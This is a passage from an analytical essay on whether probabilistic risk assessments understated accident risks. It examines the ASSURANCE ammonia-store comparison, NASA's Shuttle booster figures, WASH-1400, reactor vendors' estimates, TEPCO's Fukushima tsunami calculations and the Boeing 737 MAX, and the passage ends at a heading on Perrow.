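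Failure rates are easy to check for components such as pumps. If a hundred plants with two pumps each tested every pump monthly, they would make 2,400 starts a year and see about 24 failures at a failure rate of 1%. One year of records would give the rate to within roughly 20%, so it would soon be clear if an estimate had been too optimistic.

Flood records are too short to show directly how rare a great flood is. A hundred years of records without one show with 95% confidence only that the frequency is below about 3 in 100 per year. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000 per year would take 30,000 years of records without such a flood. Analysts have to extrapolate from smaller events, and their estimates depend on the model they choose. A major 1990 NRC study presented its earthquake risks twice, once with hazard estimates from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory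 and once with estimates from the Electric Power Research Institute. Siu and colleagues note that methods for some natural hazards, such as tsunamis, are less mature than those for failures inside the plant.

Failure data are also limited for new equipment. If a new valve works in all of its first 50 tests, its failure probability could still be as high as 6%. Analysts can use the failure rate of older valves, but engineers have already fixed the early faults in those designs, so the rate may be too low for the new valve. For the same reason, estimates for a mature rocket understated the risk to the first Shuttle crews.

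The inputs that analysts can check, such as pump failure rates, were not too optimistic. Analysts can't check whether the estimates for rare events such as floods were too optimistic, and a rare flood may contribute more to the total estimated risk than all pump failures combined.

### Seven teams, one ammonia store

Even with good data, analysts have to decide how to apply them. In the European ASSURANCE project (1998–2001), seven teams from companies, government bodies and universities assessed the same ammonia store. The European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, and the Risø laboratory in Denmark coordinated the work. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

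Six of the teams calculated frequencies. (The seventh counted the independent barriers that would have to fail.) After comparing the first results, the coordinators had the teams recalculate with common assumptions about the plant:

| Failure | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, at first | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 7,000 | 44 |
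| The arm for unloading ships breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| The arm for unloading trucks breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The estimates for the 10-inch pipe show how little of the disagreement came from the failure data. The teams' basic failure rates per metre differed by only about a factor of two. But they assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and some treated the pipe as always in use while one counted only 20 hours a year. Using the same length and hours for every team removed nearly all of the difference.

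The estimates for the truck arm were harder to judge. One team divided the failure into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. It found data only for the first and guessed the rest. The guesses made up most of its estimate of about 2 in 1,000 per year. No other team's estimate was above 6 in a million. Lauridsen and colleagues call the high estimate exceptionally pessimistic, but the exercise had no accident record to check the estimates against.

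Using the same assumptions doesn't always bring teams' estimates closer together. When teams estimated the risk of a truck tank bursting, shared assumptions widened the spread because one team's estimate rose from 7 in a billion to nearly 5 in a million.

The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a leak. If a ship's tank ruptured over water, they expected between 8% and 60% of the ammonia to evaporate. Their estimates of how many people an accident with a frequency of one in 100,000 per year would affect ran from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. (The coordinators had invented a dense population nearby to bring out such differences.)

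These spreads probably overstate how much real assessments disagree, because the teams visited the site only once and had limited access to its staff. The teams also agreed much more closely on rankings than on numerical estimates. In the first round, all six ranked the bursting truck tank last. This supports using a PRA to decide which hazard to fix first, even where its total risk estimate deserves little trust. The simulator studies of operator error also found rough agreement on which tasks were hard but wide disagreement on the probabilities.

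In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, each team stated an error range for its estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues report that these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. If two teams' ranges for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one range must miss the true value.

Analysts can agree much more closely when they follow the same handbook. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch comparison of five sets of tools, found results largely within a factor of ten of each other, with the least disagreement where the national guidelines prescribed the method. But this agreement doesn't show that the results are right, because analysts who take the same wrong failure rate from a handbook can all reach similar wrong estimates.

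## Did institutional and commercial pressure lower the published numbers?

An input can also be too low because the organisation paying for the study chose it. In the first risk study of the Space Shuttle, NASA replaced the historical failure rate of solid-fuel rockets with a much lower one. The evidence about reactors is weaker. American officials withheld one alarming reactor study and oversold the results of another, but little evidence suggests that they dictated the estimated accident frequencies.

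Pressure from a sponsor can affect a risk estimate at four points. The sponsor can narrow the study's scope to leave out an awkward hazard, supply the inputs, keep the result unpublished (or avoid commissioning a study at all), or attach a reassuring summary to a careful report. The first two change the calculation itself, while the last two change what everyone else believes about the risk. Documents can often establish that one of these things happened but seldom the motive, because managers who sincerely think a machine is safe will make many of the same choices as managers who want it to look safe.

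### NASA stops calculating

Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a NASA study during the Apollo Moon programme estimated the chance of success at less than 5%. The agency's administrator felt that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and ended the work. In March 1986, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress that the results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*.

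The Apollo estimate was too pessimistic. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded, and the crew of the other one returned safely. If each mission had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the analysts had used deliberately cautious failure rates for the subsystems instead of average ones, which made the total failure probability far too high. NASA therefore had a technical reason to distrust the method. But according to Jones, the administrator was concerned about the damage the numbers could do, and nobody could yet know that the missions would go so well.

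For the Shuttle, NASA relied mainly on lists of critical items, meaning parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or end the mission. Engineers wrote a justification for flying with each one. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) calls these methods largely qualitative and says the justifications served to accept the design as it was. Such a list doesn't give an overall probability of losing the vehicle or the mission, and it treats a part that fails once in a million flights the same as one that fails once in a hundred if either failure would destroy the vehicle.

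### The booster figures

NASA could not avoid probabilities altogether, because it planned to launch plutonium-powered spacecraft and the White House used accident odds to decide whether to allow such launches. The first study for this purpose, the Wiggins estimate of 1982, identified the solid-fuel boosters as the greatest danger. Rockets of that type had failed at launch about once in 40 times. Jones reports that NASA used "engineering judgment" to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, which is 25 to 250 times lower than the past failure rate.

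The Air Force had Teledyne Energy Systems review that study. The reviewers complained that its analysts had collected failure data and then disregarded it, "apparently per sponsor direction". They thought the boosters' record suggested a failure rate of about 1 in 100. Robert Weatherwax, a risk analyst who worked on the question for the Air Force, arrived at about 1 in 35 in 1983. Part of the difference may come from counting failures per booster or per flight, since the Shuttle had two boosters and a rate of 1 in 70 for each would give about 1 in 35 per flight. The reviewers also said the earlier study had openly acknowledged that its low figures had no quantitative basis, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mass Rep Demands Explanation on Booster*.

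Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe the same pattern in the Shuttle studies before Challenger. The studies had small budgets, a restricted scope and limits on which data the analysts could use. NASA required the analysts to treat its own experts' opinions as data, and those experts put the chance of booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without formal analysis. The analysts then estimated the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at about one in several thousand.

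These accounts establish that the sponsor influenced both the scope and the inputs. The effect on the answer was large:

| Assumed failure rate of each booster | Chance of at least one booster failure in 25 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% |

Challenger was the 25th flight, and a booster destroyed it.

NASA's motive is less certain. Silveira told Congress that the historical rates did not reflect advances in rocket design or the extra safety margins of rockets that carry people. Those are legitimate reasons to adjust a historical rate, but they don't determine the size of the adjustment. A federal panel that reviewed launches with nuclear material had studied booster failures repeatedly since at least 1983 and raised its disagreement with NASA several times. Weeks before the Challenger accident, it settled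 on a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and one of its chairmen testified that the panel "couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach NASA's figure. Even the panel's estimate was 25 times lower than the historical rate of 1 in 40.

### Where 1 in 100,000 came from

The managers' figure was what Silveira called a "design objective", which NASA believed it had met through engineering judgment, and not the result of a PRA. In a February 1985 safety document that Feynman quotes, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried a crew, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

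Witnesses and documents also give the same number, 1 in 100,000, for different events: a booster failure, a main engine failure, the loss of the whole vehicle, and a breach of the container around the plutonium. These cannot all be right. If the boosters and the engines each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Shuttle, the total chance of losing it would be about 2 in 100,000 before counting other causes. Some of the repetition may be loose reporting, but it is what one would expect if NASA had used a round number as a target.

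A chance of 1 in 100,000 would mean that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose one. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought a failure rate below 1 in 100 was possible with special care, but doubted that the technology of the day could reach 1 in 1,000.

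Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman based his own estimate on the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so he expected at least one such failure per engine in 500 missions. He would not put the risk any lower, even before adding the faults that engineers knew about and had not fixed.

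The two lowest figures in the table came from the agency's managers and the company that sold the engines, who had the most to lose from a high estimate. This fits the idea that pressure lowers estimates, but there are only four opinions to compare, and Feynman gathered them after the accident, when engineers had reason to sound more worried than they might have a year earlier.

Feynman concluded that management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but left open whether this was meant for outsiders or for NASA itself. In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019), Jones blames politics and argues that over-optimistic advocacy often distorts projects. The Shuttle was unpopular and often in danger of cancellation, so NASA promised frequent, cheap flights to win support. Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch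 Challenger, found mistakes rather than misconduct. The managers had followed NASA's rules and sincerely thought the known fault in the booster joints was an acceptable risk.

The two explanations are compatible, since managers in a programme that depends on good news can come to believe it. A purely technical error is less plausible. Cross and Vesely point out that PRAs tend to describe a mature vehicle and so understate the risk of early flights, but Feynman's estimate for mature rockets was still about 2,000 times higher than NASA's.

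After Challenger, NASA had to pay for an independent PRA before it could launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe to Jupiter. The median estimate was a 1 in 78 chance of losing the Shuttle, more than a thousand times the managers' old figure. Any honest analyst would have raised the estimate after the accident, but the rocket failure record and the Shuttle's own near misses were available earlier. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later calculation showing that the near misses alone could have indicated a much higher risk before the accident.

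### Why the government commissioned WASH-1400

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated American reactors before the NRC, also had a legal duty to promote them. In the 1950s, companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident might bankrupt them. The AEC studied the worst accidents it could imagine and published the results in 1957 as WASH-740. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the study helped persuade Congress to pass the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability.

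WASH-740 described alarming consequences but gave no calculated probabilities for them. Some of the experts the AEC consulted refused even to guess, because a guess would suggest that the probabilities could be worked out.

When the AEC updated the study in 1965, the estimated consequences were much worse because reactors had grown. The AEC hoped that probabilities would put the results in context and hired a Californian company to calculate them. The company estimated between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ catastrophic accidents per year. At the lower end, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. The AEC recognised that the numbers were not credible. It then decided not to publish the update, partly because of its flaws and partly because of how the public might react, as Bartel recounts in the NRC's history of the episode.

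The AEC kept bad news from the public and turned to probabilities in the hope that they would be reassuring. But it also rejected a low number it already had, so it was not willing to use just any low number.

WASH-1400 began as a response to political pressure, though accounts differ on which senator's request mattered more. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear power, asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. The Inspector General gives more weight to a letter from Senator John Pastore, who asked for a probabilistic evaluation during a public dispute over whether emergency cooling systems would work. The AEC's first reply lacked the probabilities, so the agency began WASH-1400 in the summer of 1972.

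The choice of contractor has also raised suspicion. Downer (2013) reports in *Disowning Fukushima* that Brookhaven National Laboratory had overseen the earlier studies and was the preferred contractor for this one. Brookhaven objected that predicting probabilities from such meagre data would be "charlatanism", and the AEC eventually replaced it. This account is second-hand and gets some of the chronology wrong, treating WASH-1400 and the "Rasmussen report" as two studies and dating the latter to 1967, although they are the same 1975 document. If the story is right, the AEC preferred a contractor who would produce a number, but not necessarily a low one, because Brookhaven's objection applied equally to high numbers. Norman Rasmussen, who led the study, had warned the AEC that the results might be quite inaccurate.

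The WASH-1400 estimate does not appear to have been produced to give a desired result. Bartel notes that the study found accidents to be more frequent than people had expected, though mostly less harmful. Robert Budnitz, a member of the group that criticised the study in 1978, said in 2015 that its frequencies were "more or less right".

### A confident summary

The presentation is easier to fault. In 1974, before the study was finished, AEC chairman Dixy Lee Ray told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. Poker odds are exact, whereas the study's probabilities were very uncertain. The executive summary made similar comparisons with air crashes, earthquakes and other disasters.

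Congressman Morris Udall held hearings on the report in March 1977 and asked for a new summary, citing a widespread belief that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC offered an independent technical review instead. The reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, reported in September 1978. They agreed with Udall about the summary, which they thought claimed far more than the main report supported.

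In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It also stated that it did not regard the study's estimates of overall accident risk as reliable, in words that Raju quotes. (Raju dates the statement to 1978 and the Inspector General dates Udall's request to the same year. Bartel gives exact dates for the 1977 hearing and the NRC's reply, and cites newspaper headlines about the statement from 20 January 1979.)

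In its statement, the NRC called the numbers unreliable. This is sometimes taken as an admission that they were too low, but Lewis's group had been unable to tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low. The review does establish that the public heard the results with most of the uncertainty removed.

### The vendors' figures

Reactor vendors have a more direct commercial interest in low estimates, and their figures are lower than WASH-1400's by a factor of 70 or more. In their published assessments, Areva gave about 7 in 10 million per reactor-year and Westinghouse about 5 in 10 million. Indian officials claimed even lower risks, with less calculation to support them. Officials of the state nuclear company gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, but Raju could not find the study behind that figure. A former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission put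 the chance of an accident at "1-in-infinity".

Indian guidelines ask for a figure below 1 in 100,000 for a new plant, and Areva's is 14 times lower than that. If vendors were adjusting their results to satisfy regulators, one would expect figures just under the limit. Vendors may still want to report lower figures than their competitors. Extra backups can also produce a very low figure without anyone cheating, as in the example of the two-pump plant, where the analysis left out the flood.

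Commercial pressure and technical error could both explain General Electric's one-in-a-million estimate. In 1964 the company's staff admitted that their long effort to model reactor accidents had failed. Two years later the company produced the estimate, which treated three subsystems as independent. It may have wanted a number to show customers, but assuming independence was also an ordinary technical mistake.

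During certification of the 787, Boeing estimated that the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events that soon would have been about one in 74,000. The estimate was almost certainly far too low, and Boeing had a commercial reason to want it low, but the numbers alone are not enough to establish that this motive lowered the estimate.

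### Do vendors believe their own numbers?

Raju examines how vendors behave when their own money is at stake. A 2010 Indian law lets a plant's operator recover some of the compensation for an accident from the supplier if substandard equipment caused the accident. The law caps total compensation at about 25 billion rupees, or roughly $400 million. French and American suppliers objected, and the dispute had kept them from signing any contracts by the time Raju wrote.

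Suppose a supplier had to cover the whole capped amount. At the claimed frequency for Kudankulam, the expected cost would be

0.0000001 per year × 25 billion rupees = 2,500 rupees per year

or about $40 per reactor. Nobody would abandon a reactor sale over $40 a year. Raju then substitutes the historical rate of large releases, about 3.3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a damage estimate of $200 billion for Fukushima. The expected cost becomes about $66 million a year, or roughly a tenth of the price of the electricity. Raju infers that the industry privately expects accidents at something closer to the historical rate.

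The calculation changes both the damage estimate and the accident frequency, and both affect the result. With damage of $200 billion and Areva's own frequency for large releases, 7.69 in 100 million, the expected cost is about $15,000 a year. If Areva believed its analysis but allowed a 1% chance that the historical rate was correct, the expected cost would be about $675,000 a year, which is 44 times as much but still only about 0.1% of the price of the electricity. Moderate doubt about the PRA is therefore not enough to explain the suppliers' refusal if they care only about average costs.

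Companies consider the size of a possible loss as well as its average cost. A loss of $200 billion would destroy almost any supplier, so a firm may reasonably refuse even a tiny chance of it, though it would accept the same chance of a small loss. Insurers cannot spread such a loss over thousands of similar policies, so they charge much more than the average cost or refuse to insure it. Raju accepts that insurers would want a much higher premium for so large a loss, but argues that this matters because the accident rate is not negligible. A supplier might also fear lawsuits over accidents that the operator caused, or worry that accepting liability in India would lead other countries to demand it.

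The history of liability limits also weakens the inference that companies wanted them because they disbelieved PRAs. American companies demanded this protection in the 1950s, before anyone had produced a credible estimate of accident frequency and before any commercial reactor had melted down.

Fear of ruin is a less convincing explanation under India's cap, because a large supplier could survive a loss of $400 million. The suppliers' refusal even with the cap is the best evidence for Raju's argument. However, Raju notes that a future government might ignore the cap after a disaster, which weakens this evidence.

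## Were the estimates wrong, or were sound estimates ignored?

In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could flood the ground around Fukushima Daiichi's reactors to a height of 15.7 metres. Its managers asked an outside committee to study the question. In 2011, a tsunami flooded parts of that ground to almost the same height. TEPCO's risk studies missed the danger because they had left tsunamis out, but TEPCO had also failed to act on the good warning from its 2008 calculation. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX involved a similar combination of missed risks and neglected warnings.

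Five questions help to sort such cases:

- Did anyone estimate the risk before the accident?
- Did the estimate cover what happened?
- Was it close to what the evidence now supports?
- Did it reach someone with the authority to act?
- What did that person do?

An estimate is at fault if it was wrong, but not if it was sound and someone with authority ignored it, as NASA did with Weatherwax's booster estimate. An organisation may hold several estimates of the same risk, so we need to ask separately whether each was wrong or ignored.

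Hindsight can make an ignored warning look more convincing than it was. Large companies receive many alarming calculations, and after an accident investigators find the one that came true. Even if an estimate was right, a sensible manager might not have acted on it at the time.

### TEPCO's tsunami estimates

The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the local sea-level reference. TEPCO's estimates use the same reference:

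| Date | Basis | Height in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Standard engineering method | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| Spring 2008 | An 1896 earthquake, moved to the sea off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 at the water intakes, up to 15.7 at the buildings |
| December 2008 | A tsunami in the year 869 | 7.8 to 8.9 at the intakes |
| February 2009 | Standard method with new seabed data | 5.4 to 6.1 |
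| March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 at the shore, 11.5 to 15.5 at the buildings |

These figures, and much of what follows about TEPCO managers' decisions, come from the company's own accident report of June 2012. TEPCO had an obvious interest in making those decisions look reasonable.

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published the standard method for estimating tsunami height in February 2002. Engineers start with the largest earthquakes known in each stretch of sea, vary their position and direction, and keep the combination that produces the highest wave at the plant. On average the result is about twice the height of the largest historical tsunami. TEPCO responded to its 2002 result by raising pump motors by 20 centimetres and sealing some openings.

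At Onagawa, a plant farther north, the same method gave 13.6 metres, and the 2011 tsunami reached 13.8. Engineers there could start from recorded great earthquakes. Nobody had recorded one along the ocean trench off Fukushima, so the method left out the possibility of one there.

In July 2002, however, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the trench, and put the chance of one within 30 years at 20%, according to 失敗学会, a Japanese society for the study of failure. That is a rate of about one every 134 years. If a quarter of them struck off Fukushima and each of those flooded the reactors, the plant would lose its cooling about once in 540 years, nearly 40 times the mean core damage frequency in American PRAs. The one-quarter share is only an illustration, and some of these earthquakes would not have flooded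 the buildings, but the official forecast was alarming enough to belong in a risk study.

In 2006, TEPCO engineers presented a paper at a nuclear engineering conference that estimated how often tsunamis would exceed each height, using Fukushima as a test case. Reuters reported in March 2011 that, on the paper's most cautious assumptions, a tsunami had roughly a 10% chance of reaching or passing the plant's defences within 50 years, or about one in 475 per year. Such a wave could threaten the seawater pumps, which stood 4 metres above the reference level, without reaching the reactor buildings. TEPCO treated the method as experimental. Epstein explains that the company had not adopted it because the JSCE had not yet accepted it.

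Power companies and the regulator had also discussed what a larger wave would do. Notes from their study group in August 2006 recorded that a 14-metre tsunami could flood the turbine buildings and knock out the plant's power equipment, according to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012). The regulator did not confirm whether the companies had passed this on internally.

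### Who saw the 15.7-metre figure

New safety guidelines in 2006 required plants to withstand even extremely rare tsunamis but did not define how rare. TEPCO's civil engineers worried that ignoring the government's forecast could delay their review. To see what the forecast implied, they modeled the 1896 earthquake, which had struck farther north, as if it had struck off Fukushima.

On 10 June 2008 the engineers showed the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, who ran the department responsible for tsunami estimates. Muto asked for more detail and for possible countermeasures. At a second meeting on 31 July, the engineers described an offshore breakwater that would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. It would lower the water at the seawater pumps by only one or two metres, and waves reflected off it might endanger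 nearby towns. But the engineers also said that a longer breakwater, combined with a seawall of several metres beside the buildings, could deal with the flood.

Muto and Yoshida decided to keep using the standard method and to ask the JSCE how to treat earthquakes off Fukushima. They reported this to Ichiro Takekuro, the head of the nuclear division. They reasoned that the standard method was already cautious and that the government had supplied no earthquake model for calculating a wave. One outside expert had thought TEPCO should take the forecast into account, while another had called it a difficult question.

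Asking for advice was defensible, but doing nothing to protect the plant in the meantime was much less so. The JSCE committee that wrote the standard method included members from 11 nuclear power companies, as Epstein notes, so TEPCO was partly asking its own industry. TEPCO put off its full report on tsunami safety, and by December 2010 it planned internally to submit the results between 2011 and about 2015. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), the company briefed the regulator in 2009 on the tsunami of 869 and met the regulator again in March 2011, four days before the disaster.

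TEPCO later described the 2008 figure as a trial based on severe assumptions "without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. Shimazaki, a seismologist who had led the panel behind the government's forecast, replies in *予測されたにもかかわらず，被害想定から外された巨大津波* (2017) that the figure roughly matched the real tsunami and that the forecast was therefore sound.

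The match was partly luck, because the calculation assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake and the government's panel had not expected one as large as the magnitude 9.0 that struck. The calculated wave was also about three metres too low at the shore. Still, the plant needed protection from high water whatever the cause, and even a much less accurate calculation would have shown that water could rise above the plant's 10-metre ground level.

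The calculation therefore identified the danger, came close to the tsunami's actual height and reached managers who could have acted. But it did not give a frequency, so they could not compare the tsunami with the plant's other risks. TEPCO had studied tsunami frequencies in 2006 but did not combine that study with the calculation in its risk studies.

### What inquiries and courts decided

The Japanese parliament's inquiry, NAIIC, concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was "profoundly manmade" and that people should have foreseen it. International House of Japan (2026) quotes a 2012 American industry report suggesting that a culture of questioning assumptions might have helped TEPCO cope with the tsunami.

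Judges have disagreed. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion, in a suit brought by 48 shareholders, Fortune (2022) reports. The court held that TEPCO could have made important rooms watertight in about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). If that work had begun in July 2008, it would have finished in time, but the breakwater, which would have taken four years, would not.

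In the criminal case, however, the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on 5 March 2025, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the Tokyo High Court cancelled the 13-trillion-yen order on 6 June, ruling that nobody could have foreseen so large a tsunami. (JURIST attributes a predicted height of 15.6 metres to the government's 2002 assessment, but TEPCO's own 2008 calculation produced the figure of 15.7 metres.) The shareholders' lawyers said they would appeal. One of them, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected that the ruling would excuse any negligence, because nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis, according to MarketBeat.

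Courts have also considered whether acting on the estimate would have prevented the accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court found the state not liable, because the accident might well have happened even if the government had ordered protective measures. The judges noted that the real tsunami was larger than the calculated one and came over the east side of the site as well as the south. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court followed that ruling and ordered TEPCO, but not the state, to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). Japanese law makes a reactor's operator pay for accident damage regardless of fault, so such awards don't show that the operator was negligent.

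The tsunami's probability could have been unacceptably high even if a court found that nobody could have foreseen it. If a flood comes on average once in 540 years, an executive who serves for five years has a 99% chance of not seeing one during that time. A judge might reasonably decline to punish that executive, but a risk analyst would still treat the flood as the plant's most urgent problem.

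### The 737 MAX

In its risk assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing included the malfunction that caused both crashes but assumed that pilots would deal with it quickly. The aircraft had a new control system, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could keep pushing the nose down in normal flight.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and respond within about four seconds. It therefore rated a malfunction in normal flight as well short of catastrophic and let MCAS act on a single sensor. A congressional report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's tests of pilots'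 reactions to MCAS had not simulated the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

The certification estimate was therefore wrong because of a bad input, similar to the optimistic response times in the nuclear simulator studies. Boeing also had evidence that this input was wrong.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motor that the MCAS software controlled. On 3 December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a design change, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

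The estimate covered the danger, and the regulator that made it had the power to ground the aircraft. But by that estimate, a short delay carried little risk. The analysts assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. With roughly 350 aircraft in service, the three months before the second crash were about 90 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash in that time would have been about 1%.

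That low figure depended on another optimistic assumption about pilots. The FAA's analysts assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. By then, investigators knew the fault had occurred on two flights, both by the same Lion Air aircraft. The first crew recovered and the second crashed. If 99% of crews responded correctly, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights was about 2%.

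Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate. But if half of all crews would have failed, and the crash estimate rises in proportion, the chance of another crash within three months was about 40%. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes was probably much too low, but it was already reason enough to ground the aircraft.

### Explaining an accident away

Downer, a sociologist, argues that after every accident, nuclear experts protect the credibility of risk assessment by explaining why that accident should not count against it. Downer finds four such explanations in public statements about Fukushima and accepts that each contains some truth.

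Some experts denied that the assessment had failed. The American Nuclear Society suggested that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'" because the tsunami was larger than the plant's designers had planned for. This defence is fair if analysts had published a frequency for larger tsunamis and included the likely damage in their total, because one such flood would then be compatible with the estimate. But Downer points out that choosing which hazards to plan for is part of assessing the risk. If every event outside the designers' assumptions is excluded from the record, no accident caused by a bad assumption can count against the estimate.

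Another explanation is that the failed plant was unlike others. Chernobyl's design was different, and an analyst who had said so before the accident could fairly leave it out of a test of American PRAs. This defence is weaker for Fukushima, which had an American reactor design that 23 plants in the United States still used. Downer also recalls that in 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency called a meltdown like Three Mile Island's "practically impossible" in reactors of Chernobyl's type. If people exclude each type of reactor only after it has an accident, the remaining types will always have a perfect record.

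Experts can also blame people who broke the rules. This is fair when an estimate openly assumes that staff will follow a particular procedure and someone else is responsible for making sure they do. But an estimate that claims to cover the plant's whole risk has to include violations, and even rare ones matter when the claimed accident frequency is very low. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 reactor-years, somebody breaks a rule badly enough to create a 1% chance of core damage. That adds one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, about 14 times the published total for the EPR.

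Saying that TEPCO ignored a sound estimate is a defence of this kind. It is fair to the engineers who made the 2008 calculation, but it does not excuse the risk studies that left tsunamis out. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) adds that showing one accident was preventable doesn't show that all accidents are, just as the police could have prevented any particular crime but cannot prevent all crime.

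The last explanation is that engineers have found the fault and fixed it. This has worked in aviation, where engineers have learned from billions of flights and thousands of accidents how to make airliners safer and whether their changes worked. Reactors have had too few accidents for engineers to learn this way, and nobody would accept as many as it would take. A repair can still justify a lower estimate if analysts can show which accident sequences it affects and by how much. But the explanation becomes untestable when people treat each accident as the last lesson the industry needed. Protecting a plant from tsunamis gives analysts little information about the next hazard they have overlooked.

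### How risk analysts reply

Analysts object that few of them claim the certainty Downer attacks. Downer acknowledges that participants at a 2010 meeting between NASA and the NRC stressed that all models are wrong but some are useful. The NRC's policy is to use PRA alongside safety margins and backup systems, so a plant can still be protected if the total risk estimate is wrong. Downer answers that governments still rely on the low totals when they leave the cost of accidents out of energy decisions or neglect emergency planning. Better calculations alone would not answer this criticism, because it is about how governments use the numbers.

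Epstein, who worked in the field, agrees that low probability estimates can give regulators and the public a false sense of security. But Epstein notes that studies around the world had identified earthquakes that disable backup generators as a leading potential cause of nuclear accidents. On this view, TEPCO should have used probabilistic methods more, because its standard method ruled out large earthquakes off Fukushima instead of giving them a probability.

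Downer goes further and argues that a one-in-a-million estimate is not useful if there is an unknown but meaningful chance that it is completely wrong. This is a strong objection to using such a figure as proof of safety, but it has much less force when the estimate is high. The FAA's analysts did not need an accurate model of pilots to justify grounding the 737 MAX, because their risk estimate was unacceptably high even with an assumption that made the aircraft look safer than it was.

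## Is adding up component failures the wrong kind of model?

Fault trees can represent most of the accidents that their critics say they miss, but only if analysts look for more than broken parts. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued after Three Mile Island that some systems will have accidents nobody can foresee. Nancy Leveson, an engineer, argues that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. If either is right, better failure data will not be enough to fix a probabilistic risk assessment.

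### Perrow's normal accidents

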